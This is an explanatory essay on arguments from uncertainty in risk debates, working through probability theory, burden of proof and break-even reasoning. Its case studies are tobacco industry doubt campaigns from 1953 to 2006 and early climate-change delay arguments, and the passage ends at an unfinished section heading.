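# Appeals to uncertainty in technology risk debates: how they have been used to delay action and to raise alarm

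## What an appeal to uncertainty claims, and what can follow from it

An appeal to uncertainty is an argument whose main premise is that people do not or cannot know something. Such arguments are common in disputes over the risks of a technology, where people usually have to decide before the evidence is complete. The two forms are the delay argument, that action should wait because nobody has proved harm, and the alarm argument, that action is urgent because nobody has ruled harm out.

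American cigarette makers used the delay form from the 1950s, when they answered studies linking smoking to lung cancer by saying that the cause of the disease was still unproven. Some forecasters in the 1990s used the alarm form about computers that stored years as two digits and might fail when 2000 arrived. Reduced to their bones, the two arguments look like this:

- We do not know that smoking causes cancer. So we should not restrict it yet.
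- We do not know that the computers will keep working. So we should prepare for a breakdown now.

Appeals to uncertainty that urge delay and those that raise alarm both go from a statement about what we know to a statement about what we should do, and in neither case does the conclusion follow without further premises. "We do not know that smoking causes cancer, so we should restrict it while we find out" is no worse as logic than "We do not know that smoking causes cancer, so we should not restrict it." The missing premises concern how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what downsides the precaution would have, and what people should do by default. An argument for or against restriction may be good if it supplies them.

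### Four things "uncertain" can mean

Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles and thirty of them are red. The colour of the next marble drawn is uncertain, but the chance of red is known, and everyone who knows the contents agrees that it is one in three.

Now suppose nobody has counted the marbles. Two people have each drawn a sample, and one estimates that 20% of the marbles are red while the other estimates 45%. They disagree about the chance of drawing red, but they can compare samples and draw more marbles, and their estimates should converge. The chance that anyone will still make marbles in 300 years is harder to estimate, because it is unclear what sample would bear on it. Arguably, nobody can estimate that chance.

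Finally, someone might say that the urn "could have serious consequences". No draw would be evidence for or against this claim, and no one can assign it a probability until the speaker says what would happen and by when. This vagueness is often innocent, but it becomes strategic vagueness when it protects the claim from refutation and helps the speaker's case.

Much confusion comes from mixing up these meanings. If one group of experts puts a danger at 10% and another at 30%, the experts disagree, but a newspaper might wrongly report that nobody has any idea how likely the danger is.

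### Knight, Keynes and Ramsey

A chance that nobody can soundly estimate is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. People can calculate the probability of rolling a given number on a perfect die. They cannot calculate the probability of a building fire that way, but an insurer can count past fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few situations are similar enough to his to be a useful guide. He makes an estimate, then estimates how far to trust it.

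This difference matters because a business can treat a measurable risk as an ordinary cost. A champagne maker loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and adds the loss to the price, but the factory owner can't do the same without a steady rate of loss.

Knight saw the boundary between risk and uncertainty as gradual, with cases ranging from the insurer's tables to the unique judgment, and thought that some basis for comparison probably always exists. People who invoke him tend to leave out his concession that someone facing a single isolated decision acts the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. The person roughly estimates the probability of the outcome and treats it like any other odds. Knight added that few decisions are truly isolated, since errors partly cancel over a lifetime, and that the exception is a decision that stakes a whole fortune or a life.

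John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that the prospect of a European war is uncertain in his sense, as is the price of copper twenty years ahead, but roulette is not. Of such uncertain matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." Yet he added immediately that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. He was criticizing economic theory that hid this ignorance. According to Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, Keynes saw uncertainty as a matter of degree, with measurable risk as the special case. So neither economist gives much support to a speaker who argues that we should wait, or hurry, simply because an outcome is incalculable.

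The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already supplied the basis for a reply to both in 1926. He tied a person's degree of belief to the bets that person would accept. If a bet wins 1 − α when an event happens and loses α when it does not, its expected gain is p(1 − α) − (1 − p)α, or p − α, where p is the person's probability for the event. Someone who is indifferent between the two sides of the bet therefore has a probability of exactly α. This holds even if the event is unique or no statistics exist. On this view, a government that cares only about expected cost and declines to spend 5 to avert a loss of 100 is acting as though the chance of the loss were below 5%, even if its ministers say the future is unknowable.

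This is a stronger point about choice than about knowledge. A number inferred from someone's behaviour describes that person, and may be a poor guide to the world. Behaviour also does not always fit a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard counterexample, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single probability fits both. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a more ordinary explanation, arguing that people are wary of bets in general because someone who offers one may know something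 they do not.

### Ranges of probability

A middle course is to represent a belief as a range of probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of exactly one third, while blue's could be anything from zero to two thirds. The range can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold a precise probability consistent with the evidence. Someone whose range for an event is 10% to 30% might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, sell such a ticket for 30 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Ramsey then has no single price from which to infer a probability. But a regulator cannot refuse to trade, because leaving a product on sale is also a choice, so Ramsey's point still largely applies to regulators.

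Using a range of probabilities also creates problems. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails; the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Either bet could be good or bad on its own, so a person with a wide range may turn down each one. Turning down both is foolish, since together they pay 5 however the coin lands. Elga argued that no rule for choosing with ranges could forbid this, and later acknowledged that one could, but contributors to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and others still dispute which rule is best. It seems wise, at least, to judge related precautions together.

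The widest range, from 0 to 100%, is worse because evidence cannot change it. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if a hazard is real as it is if the hazard is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, someone who began at 1% to 30% should move to roughly 9% to 81%. Someone who began at 0 to 100% stays there, because every final value can be reached from some starting value in that range. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as what complete ignorance means, and noted that evidence can still change ranges close to that extreme. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

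A speaker who claims total ignorance about a risk, and means it literally, cannot then cite the next accident as evidence of danger or the next year without accidents as evidence of safety.

### Why "fifty-fifty" is not neutral

People who want a probability but have no evidence often choose 50%, reasoning that the event will either happen or not. The rule behind this, which Keynes named the principle of indifference, gives each alternative the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one over another.

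But the answer depends on how someone lists the alternatives. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science Norton uses Keynes's example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. The book is either red or not red, so red gets a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half, and the probabilities of these three mutually exclusive possibilities add up to one and a half.

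Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible and giving each smallest piece an equal probability works for two fair coins, where "one head" splits into two cases, but not for colours, which form a continuous spectrum. If probability is shared equally by wavelength, light between 400 and 500 nanometres is as probable as light between 600 and 700. In frequency, those bands are about 150 and 70 terahertz wide, so sharing equally by frequency makes the first band more than twice as probable as the second. Someone who knows nothing about the colour has no reason to prefer either scale. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand found three answers, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, to one question about a randomly chosen chord of a circle, and concluded that the question was badly posed.

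The probability someone assigns to disaster from an unfamiliar technology can likewise depend on how they list the outcomes, even if they have learned nothing about the technology. If they treat each outcome as equally likely, "disaster or no disaster" gives disaster a probability of one half, and "disaster, moderate harm or no harm" gives it one third. Someone who lists four kinds of disaster and a single "all is well" gets four fifths, and a long list of ways for things to go right would lower the figure again.

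Norton agrees with the principle that people should treat two possibilities alike when the evidence does not favor either one, but he thinks a probability cannot always express that treatment. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Yet completely neutral evidence supports "A or B" no more than it supports A. He also warns against treating evidence that fails to support a claim as evidence against it.

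### When missing evidence counts

The argument from ignorance rests on that confusion. It concludes either that a technology is safe because nobody has shown that it is harmful, or that it is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe.

Still, finding no evidence of harm can be good evidence against it if a search would probably have found some. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new product has a hidden fault, and that the fault, if present, causes an unmistakable reaction in one user in a thousand. If the fault is present, a trial of 100 people would catch at least one reaction only about 10% of the time, while a trial of 3,000 would do so about 95% of the time. If either trial found no reactions, it could be reported as having "found no evidence of harm", but the chance of a fault would drop only to 28% after the smaller trial, compared with 2% after the larger one.

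The same arithmetic applies to missing evidence of safety. A failed attempt to show that a product is safe is evidence against the product only if a safe one would probably have passed the test. If hardly any product could pass, or if nobody has run a test, the missing evidence reveals very little about whether the product is safe.

### Burden of proof and the two errors

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence is not good enough. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses, because the law treats convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty. A company generally has to show that a new medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it. Each rule reflects a judgment about two possible errors. A false positive means acting against a harm that is not there, and a false negative means missing a harm that is. With the same evidence, a stricter standard of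 proof leads to fewer false positives but more false negatives, and reducing both requires better evidence.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this judgment. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs much more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

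Richard Jeffrey objected a few years later that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let whoever must decide weigh the consequences of error. Rudner had partly anticipated this objection by arguing that scientists who report a probability have already accepted that the evidence supports that figure. Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by looking at how toxicologists studied dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants. Pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver as cancerous or not, well before anyone had a probability to report. If they tended to classify doubtful slides as cancerous, the final result would be more likely to overstate the danger of dioxins, and the opposite tendency would make it more likely to understate the danger.

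Douglas also argued that the consequences of an error can properly affect how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, but are not a reason to believe it. This limit applies equally to delay and alarm arguments. It is a mistake to infer that a disaster is likely because it would be terrible, or that a harm is unlikely because regulating it would be expensive.

### A worked example

The costs of the two errors determine how probable a loss must be to justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $5 and would prevent a loss of $100. A false positive wastes the $5, while a false negative costs $95, the loss minus what the precaution would have cost. The precaution is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. This break-even probability equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

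| Probability of the loss | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −4 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | +5 |
| 30% | 30 | +25 |

If the experts' estimates range from 10% to 30%, they can differ by a factor of three, but the choice is still clear because every estimate is above 5% and so favours the precaution. In this case, "the experts cannot agree" is true but gives no reason to hold back. If the estimates range from 1% to 30%, some favour the precaution and others do not, so the uncertainty leaves the choice open.

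The result depends on the inputs. A precaution that prevents only half of the loss has a break-even probability of 10%, which is the bottom of the narrower range. The formula also treats a loss of 100 as twenty times as bad as a loss of 5. That is reasonable for an insurer but much less so in the case Knight set aside, where a whole fortune or a life is at stake. The threshold should be lower in that case.

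For the range of 1% to 30%, one could compare the highest expected cost of each mistake. Paying needlessly costs at most 4 and failing to pay costs at most 25, which favours the precaution. But this rule depends heavily on the top of the range. If the 30% is there only because nobody could exclude it, the rule gives an advantage to whoever names the highest figure. Looking for an observation that would narrow the range is usually better. If the loss came from the hidden fault described above, a clean trial of 3,000 people would bring the range down to between 0.05% and 2%, entirely below break-even, while a single confirmed reaction would settle the matter in favour of the precaution. A clean trial of 100 people would leave the range at about 0.9% to 28% and the choice as open as before. Whether to pay for the precaution in the meantime depends on how long the larger trial takes and how much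 harm could occur before it ends.

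## Tobacco, 1950 to 2006: asking for more proof

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doctors disagreed about how much of the increase was real, because diagnosis had improved over the same years. Those who thought it was largely real mainly blamed cigarettes or air pollution from cars, tarred roads, factories and coal fires. Traffic and cigarette smoking had both increased, so the national figures could not show which one mattered.

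### What researchers knew by the start of 1954

The British researchers Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared individual patients instead. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and similar age who was in hospital for something other than cancer. This is a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease and looks back for differences between them and people without it.

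Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group. Nearly all the men in both groups smoked, but the ratio of smokers to non-smokers was about 324 to 1 among those with cancer, 14 times the ratio of 23 to 1 among the others. For a rare disease, that 14-fold difference is close to the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk, though here it rests on just two patients. The amounts smoked are more reliable evidence. Among male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the others. Doll and Hill estimated, on assumptions they called speculative, that people over 45 who smoked that much had about 50 times the risk of non-smokers.

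Doll and Hill spent much of the paper looking for errors in this result. The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it, and they reported smoking about as much as the other patients without the disease. The cancer was unlikely to have caused the smoking, because the habit always came before the symptoms. Doll and Hill also could not think of anything likely to cause both the habit and a cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer, but reported two facts that fitted this conclusion poorly. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, and lung cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption.

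Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other hospital patients of the same ages, 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked more than 20 a day.

Case-control studies depend on patients' memories and on a fair choice of comparison group. A cohort study avoids some of these problems by asking people about their habits first and then waiting to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill began one in 1951 by sending a questionnaire to British doctors. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976) reports that 34,440 men replied. The first results, in June 1954, showed deaths from lung cancer rising with the amount smoked, though few of the doctors had died. The second report, in 1956, put the lung cancer death rate of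 heavy smokers at about twenty times that of non-smokers.

When the American companies prepared their response in the winter of 1953, several case-control studies agreed with one another, and Wynder had produced tumours in a 1953 experiment by applying cigarette tar to the skin of mice. Cohort results were not yet available, and many independent scientists were unconvinced. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll, who was surprised by the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and physicians to accept the 1950 findings.

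### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

The chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They demanded a public relations campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, whose firm Hill & Knowlton was to run the campaign, advised them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In a memo of 24 December, Hill & Knowlton called the link between smoking and cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health".

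The result was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* places its offices in the Empire State Building, one floor below those of Hill & Knowlton, which ran it. On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. In the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), they attributed four points to "distinguished authorities":

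- Research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer.
- The authorities did not agree on what the cause was.
- There was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes".
- The statistics could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life, and numerous scientists questioned whether they were valid at all.

Some of this was true. Lung cancer does have many causes, although that is no reason to doubt that smoking is one of them. The authorities did disagree in January 1954. Even Kessler (2006), the federal judge who ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964.

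The point about statistics was much weaker. It would have been a fair comment on the national trend, since cars and tarred roads had multiplied along with cigarettes. But Doll and Hill compared patients of the same age and sex, so a rival explanation had to involve something that differed sharply between those patients, and the companies did not name anything that did.

The companies said there was "no proof" but never specified what study or result would count as proof, so they could repeat the claim however much evidence accumulated. They also said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". None of the four points supports that belief, because if nobody knew what caused lung cancer, the companies couldn't have known that cigarettes were safe.

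British officials drew a different conclusion from much the same evidence. According to the *Chronology of External Events* (1994), a timeline in the tobacco industry's archives, a government panel concluded in November 1953 that the association was real and that there was a strong presumption that smoking caused the disease. The Minister of Health reported this view to Parliament in February 1954 and warned young people in particular. A warning costs very little, so its break-even probability is low, and a strong presumption easily justified one. But ministers did not start a public education campaign until 1957, the year after British tobacco companies publicly described the evidence as "conflicting and very incomplete" and called for much more research.

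The American companies also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". This could have been the best part of their case, because waiting makes more sense while research that would settle the matter is under way. However, much of the committee's money went to basic cancer science, such as immunology, genetics and cell biology, and little of that work could have shown whether cigarettes were dangerous. Annual cigarette sales in the United States rose from 369 billion in 1954 to 488 billion in 1961, although it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed.

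### Fisher's objection

The most serious scientific objection came from R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and the most influential statistician of his time. Fisher had developed the theory of randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average even in ways that nobody has thought of, so a large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the treatment. But researchers could not ethically assign teenagers at random to smoke for forty years. Smokers choose to smoke, and whatever leads them to smoke might also make them more likely to get lung cancer.

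In articles and letters in 1957 and 1958, Fisher proposed that the common cause was genetic. He had some evidence that genes influence smoking, since identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins did. He also emphasized Doll and Hill's odd finding about inhaling, which is hard to explain if smoke in the lungs does the damage. And he thought that a precancerous condition, present for years before any symptoms, might lead people to smoke, which would weaken Doll and Hill's argument that the habit came first.

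The logic of Fisher's genetic argument is sound. If a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, smokers will have more lung cancer even if cigarettes are harmless. A larger survey of the same kind would measure the association more precisely but could not rule out such a gene. Fisher was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, which is a reason to check his evidence carefully but does not affect whether his logic is right.

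Fisher had shown that a gene could produce some association between smoking and lung cancer. The weak point in his argument is that he had not shown a gene could plausibly produce an association as large as the one researchers had found.

### Cornfield's answer

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues worked out how large the hidden factor would have to be in 1959. They accepted Fisher's premise for the sake of argument and followed its consequences:

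1. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that a gene explains the whole difference. People with the gene have a risk *a* of lung cancer, and people without it have a lower risk *b*. These risks are the same whether or not someone smokes.
2. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the gene and *q* the share of non-smokers who have it. The average risk is *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*) among smokers and *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*) among non-smokers.
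3. The observed risk ratio *R* is the first average divided by the second: *R* = [*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)] / [*b* + *q*(*a* − *b*)].
4. If only people with the gene ever get lung cancer, then *b* is zero and *R* equals *p*/*q*. If other people sometimes get it too, *b* adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which brings the ratio closer to 1. So *R* can never be greater than *p*/*q*.

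In other words, the gene must be at least *R* times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues used a risk ratio of 9 for cigarette smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have the gene, at least 90% of smokers must have it. If more than about 11% of non-smokers have it, more than 100% of smokers would need it, so the explanation fails.

Leppälä (2023) explains in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that a matching condition applies to the gene's effect on the disease. The average risk among smokers cannot exceed *a*, the risk with the gene, and the average among non-smokers cannot be less than *b*, the risk without it. So *a*/*b* must also be at least 9, which means the gene must multiply the risk of lung cancer by nine or more.

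Meeting both minimums is not enough. The 90% figure assumes that the gene is necessary for lung cancer. If the gene instead multiplies the risk by 20, which would still be an enormous effect, it has to be even more concentrated among smokers:

| Non-smokers with the gene | Smokers who must have it, if nobody else gets lung cancer | Smokers who must have it, if it multiplies the risk by 20 |
|---|---|---|
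| 1% | 9% | 51% |
| 5% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 90% | impossible |
| 12% | impossible | impossible |

This type of calculation, called a sensitivity bound, shows how large an unknown factor must be to overturn a conclusion, even before anyone has identified the factor. Leppälä calls the 1959 paper a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. A gene that met the conditions could still have existed, but people who believed in one now had something definite to look for.

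Other findings made the search harder. The 1956 report on British doctors gave a ratio of about 20 for heavy smokers, so the gene would have to be at least twenty times as common among them as among non-smokers. It would also have to become steadily more common as the number of cigarettes smoked increased. The same report found that death rates among ex-smokers were lower the longer ago they had stopped. Giving up cigarettes doesn't change a person's genes, so Fisher's explanation requires that those who stopped longest ago were the least likely to have the gene.

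In 2008, geneticists found a variant associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher had imagined. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, far too little to explain the link between smoking and the disease.

### The modern form

The statisticians Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later sharpened Cornfield's result by considering both conditions together. Let *m* be how many times as common the gene is among smokers, and *k* how many times it multiplies the risk. For any given *m* and *k*, the gene produces the largest ratio when every smoker has it. The share of non-smokers who have it is then 1/*m*, and the ratio works out as:

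*R* = *mk* / (*m* + *k* − 1)

If *m* and *k* are both 9, the largest possible ratio is 81/17, or about 4.8. So a gene that only just meets each of Cornfield's conditions explains little more than half of the observed ratio. To find what would be enough, set *m* and *k* to the same value *E* and solve for it:

*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

The E-value is the strength of association a hidden factor would need with both smoking and lung cancer to fully explain the higher risk among smokers. For a risk ratio of 9, it is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. The factor would have to be about 17.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and also multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 17.5. One figure can be lower if the other is higher, but neither can be below 9.

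The bound protects weaker findings much less. Doll and Peto reported that among male doctors under 70, the death rate from all causes was about twice as high in cigarette smokers as in lifelong non-smokers. The E-value for a ratio of 2 is 3.4. A difference of that size in wealth, drinking or diet is much easier to imagine, so Fisher's objection would have been stronger against the figure for all deaths. The E-value also deals only with hidden causes. It doesn't account for researchers choosing the wrong people to compare or recording their smoking badly, so Doll and Hill's checks on their interviewers still mattered.

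### From open question to consensus

Health officials had begun to conclude that smoking causes lung cancer before Cornfield's paper appeared. In June 1957 Britain's Medical Research Council said that direct cause and effect was the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence. A month later the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, said that the evidence increasingly pointed to the same conclusion. In November 1959 he named smoking as the main factor in the rise of lung cancer.

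In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee reported that cigarette smoking contributes substantially to deaths from certain diseases and to the overall death rate. A week later the Federal Trade Commission began work on rules for cigarette labels and advertising. Kessler dated the scientific consensus that smoking causes disease to the committee's report. But the committee wrongly classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, so when the companies later denied that nicotine was addictive, they could at first cite official support.

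The industry's public position changed much less than the science. PBS notes that forty years after the Plaza meeting, the research committee's successor had still found no proof that smoking caused any illness.

### What the companies wrote in private

In July 1963, six months before the Surgeon General's report, Brown & Williamson general counsel Addison Yeaman wrote an internal memo assessing how much the report might damage the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that top executives knew about the dangers of smoking by the early 1960s.

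The most famous private document dates from 1969. Its author, whose identity is uncertain, wrote that "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind that linked smoking with disease. Some accounts attribute the memo to R. J. Reynolds, but SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces it to the files of Brown & Williamson. In an adjacent memo in those files, the company's head of sales and public relations ordered the project. Brown & Williamson later developed advertisements for its Kool cigarettes that included text about smoking and disease, and tested them on focus groups.

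The 1969 memo is good evidence of a plan to create a controversy, but weaker evidence of what the planners believed. People often quote it as a confession that the company knew cigarettes were deadly. But the memo also mentions using the controversy to put across "the real facts", and an accompanying list of objectives describes the belief that smoking causes lung cancer as false. Someone who sincerely thought cigarettes were safe could have written both and still set out to manufacture doubt.

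The strategy is clearer in a memo of 1 May 1972 from Fred Panzer to Horace Kornegay, president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted from the court's findings, as reproduced by SourceWatch). Raising doubt without denying the charge is useful to a speaker who may be wrong. New evidence can refute the claim that cigarettes are harmless, but someone who says only that the question is open can say so again after each new study.

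Panzer called this a holding strategy and wanted to go further. Landman's *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* reports that Panzer proposed persuading the public that other explanations were "at least as possible" as smoking. One was that smokers differ from other people in heredity and constitution. The other was that many factors, including air pollution, viruses and stress, contribute to the same illnesses. The first is Fisher's hypothesis. It was reasonable in 1958 because nobody had yet worked out how large the difference between smokers and other people would have to be, but Cornfield and colleagues calculated this thirteen years before Panzer's proposal. By 1972, anyone who seriously believed the hypothesis should have been able to say which inherited trait was nine times as common among smokers. The phrase "at least as possible" is a clear case of strategic vagueness because it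 doesn't identify any such trait.

### The documents come out

Most of this correspondence would have stayed secret without a leak and a series of lawsuits. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, stole a collection of the company's papers. Copies reached Congress, and an anonymous sender called "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. A series of articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed in July 1995, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Another, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined how the industry's lawyers helped choose which scientific projects to fund.

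Litigation then forced the companies to release far more. Hirschhorn's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* puts the 1998 release at six million documents and over 35 million pages. The archive at the University of California, San Francisco now holds about 14 million documents. With a collection this large, readers can check whether a notorious memo was typical, although the companies chose what to write down and, as the court later found, destroyed some of the records.

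### The 2006 judgment and the question of intent

The US Department of Justice sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime that also allows civil suits. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury, in a trial that lasted about nine months and included 84 witnesses. She ruled for the government on 17 August 2006.

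The case depended on intent, because a company that makes a false statement in good faith has not committed fraud. Kessler found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence of harm internally before 1964. She also found that in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to deny and distort the link between smoking and disease, even though they acknowledged it in their own documents. She could therefore hold that there was no scientific consensus in those years and still find that the companies had deceived the public, because they were entitled to say that scientists disagreed but had misrepresented what they themselves had learned. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her as saying that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public".

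Summaries of the ruling tend to omit its limits. Kessler found a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. The case was civil, so the government had to show only that its account was more likely than not, although headlines such as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* suggest a criminal conviction. The finding about the companies does not extend to every scientist who doubted the evidence, and Fisher may well have believed everything he wrote. An appeals court upheld the decision in part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

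In lawsuits brought by individual smokers, the companies had by then taken a very different position, which the Stanford historian Robert Proctor described as "everyone knew but no one had proof", according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). If smokers had always known that cigarettes were dangerous, those who fell ill had only themselves to blame. It is hard to see how the evidence in 1962 could have been strong enough to make a smoker responsible for ignoring it, but too weak for the companies to stop disputing it.

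An earlier appeals ruling had limited Kessler to preventing future fraud, so she rejected a proposal from health groups that the companies spend up to $108 billion on anti-smoking programmes over 20 years. But she ordered the companies to publish corrections about the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes, cigarette design and second-hand smoke. After more than a decade of appeals and negotiation, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

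## Climate change, 1988 to 2026: uncertainty as a campaign theme

Doll and Hill had a strong statistical link between smoking and lung cancer before anyone could explain how smoke caused tumours. By 1988, in contrast, climate scientists had known for a century why carbon dioxide should warm the planet, but they could not yet show that it was responsible for the warming under way. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. A few months later, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the published research regularly.

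### What scientists knew in 1990

John Tyndall measured carbon dioxide's absorption of infrared radiation in 1859, and instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii recorded the gas's rise in the atmosphere from 1958. The IPCC said in its first report, in 1990, that it was certain that human emissions were increasing the concentrations of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the Earth's surface on average.

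The panel was much less sure of the timing, size and regional pattern of the warming. It expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C) if nobody limited emissions. The planet had already warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over a century, which fitted the models, but natural variability could have caused most of it. The panel thought scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

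In 1990, the claim that "the science is uncertain" was true of how much, how fast and where the planet would warm, but not of whether carbon dioxide warms it. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, at the bottom of the range the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that year, partly because some greenhouse gases increased less than the panel had assumed.

### Three plans for using uncertainty

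In *What to Do about Greenhouse Warming* (1990), an early case against action, the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. In a longer version written with Roger Revelle and Chauncey Starr and published the next year, he added that delay carried little risk because understanding would improve substantially within ten years. One of Revelle's former students later disputed how far Revelle had agreed with the text.

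Singer's argument for delay is fairly complete. He supplied the premises that the cigarette companies had left out, namely that drastic cuts would be expensive, that waiting would cost little, and that the wait had a rough end date. The end date makes it possible to check his argument against what happened later. In 2001 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. Singer did not treat this as the improved understanding he had been waiting for, and in 2007 he co-wrote a book attributing modern warming to a natural cycle of about 1,500 years.

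The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, convened a group in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. The group included people from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative think tanks. Its draft *Global Climate Science Communications Plan* said victory would come when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become part of the conventional wisdom. The group wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. When the New York Times revealed the draft that April, industry representatives confirmed it was authentic but said the organisations involved had not formally approved it.

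Teaching the public about real uncertainties is a respectable aim, but the planners measured success by what people believed and named no research result that would lead them to change the message.

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, was more explicit in a 2002 memo on environmental language. He advised politicians to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", because voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. He also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against his side but had not yet closed. This remark is better evidence of strategic intent than anything in the 1998 plan, because a person who sincerely doubts a finding has no reason to hurry before the evidence arrives. In 2019, Luntz told a group of US senators that he had been wrong and asked people to stop using the memo.

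### Exxon's own projections

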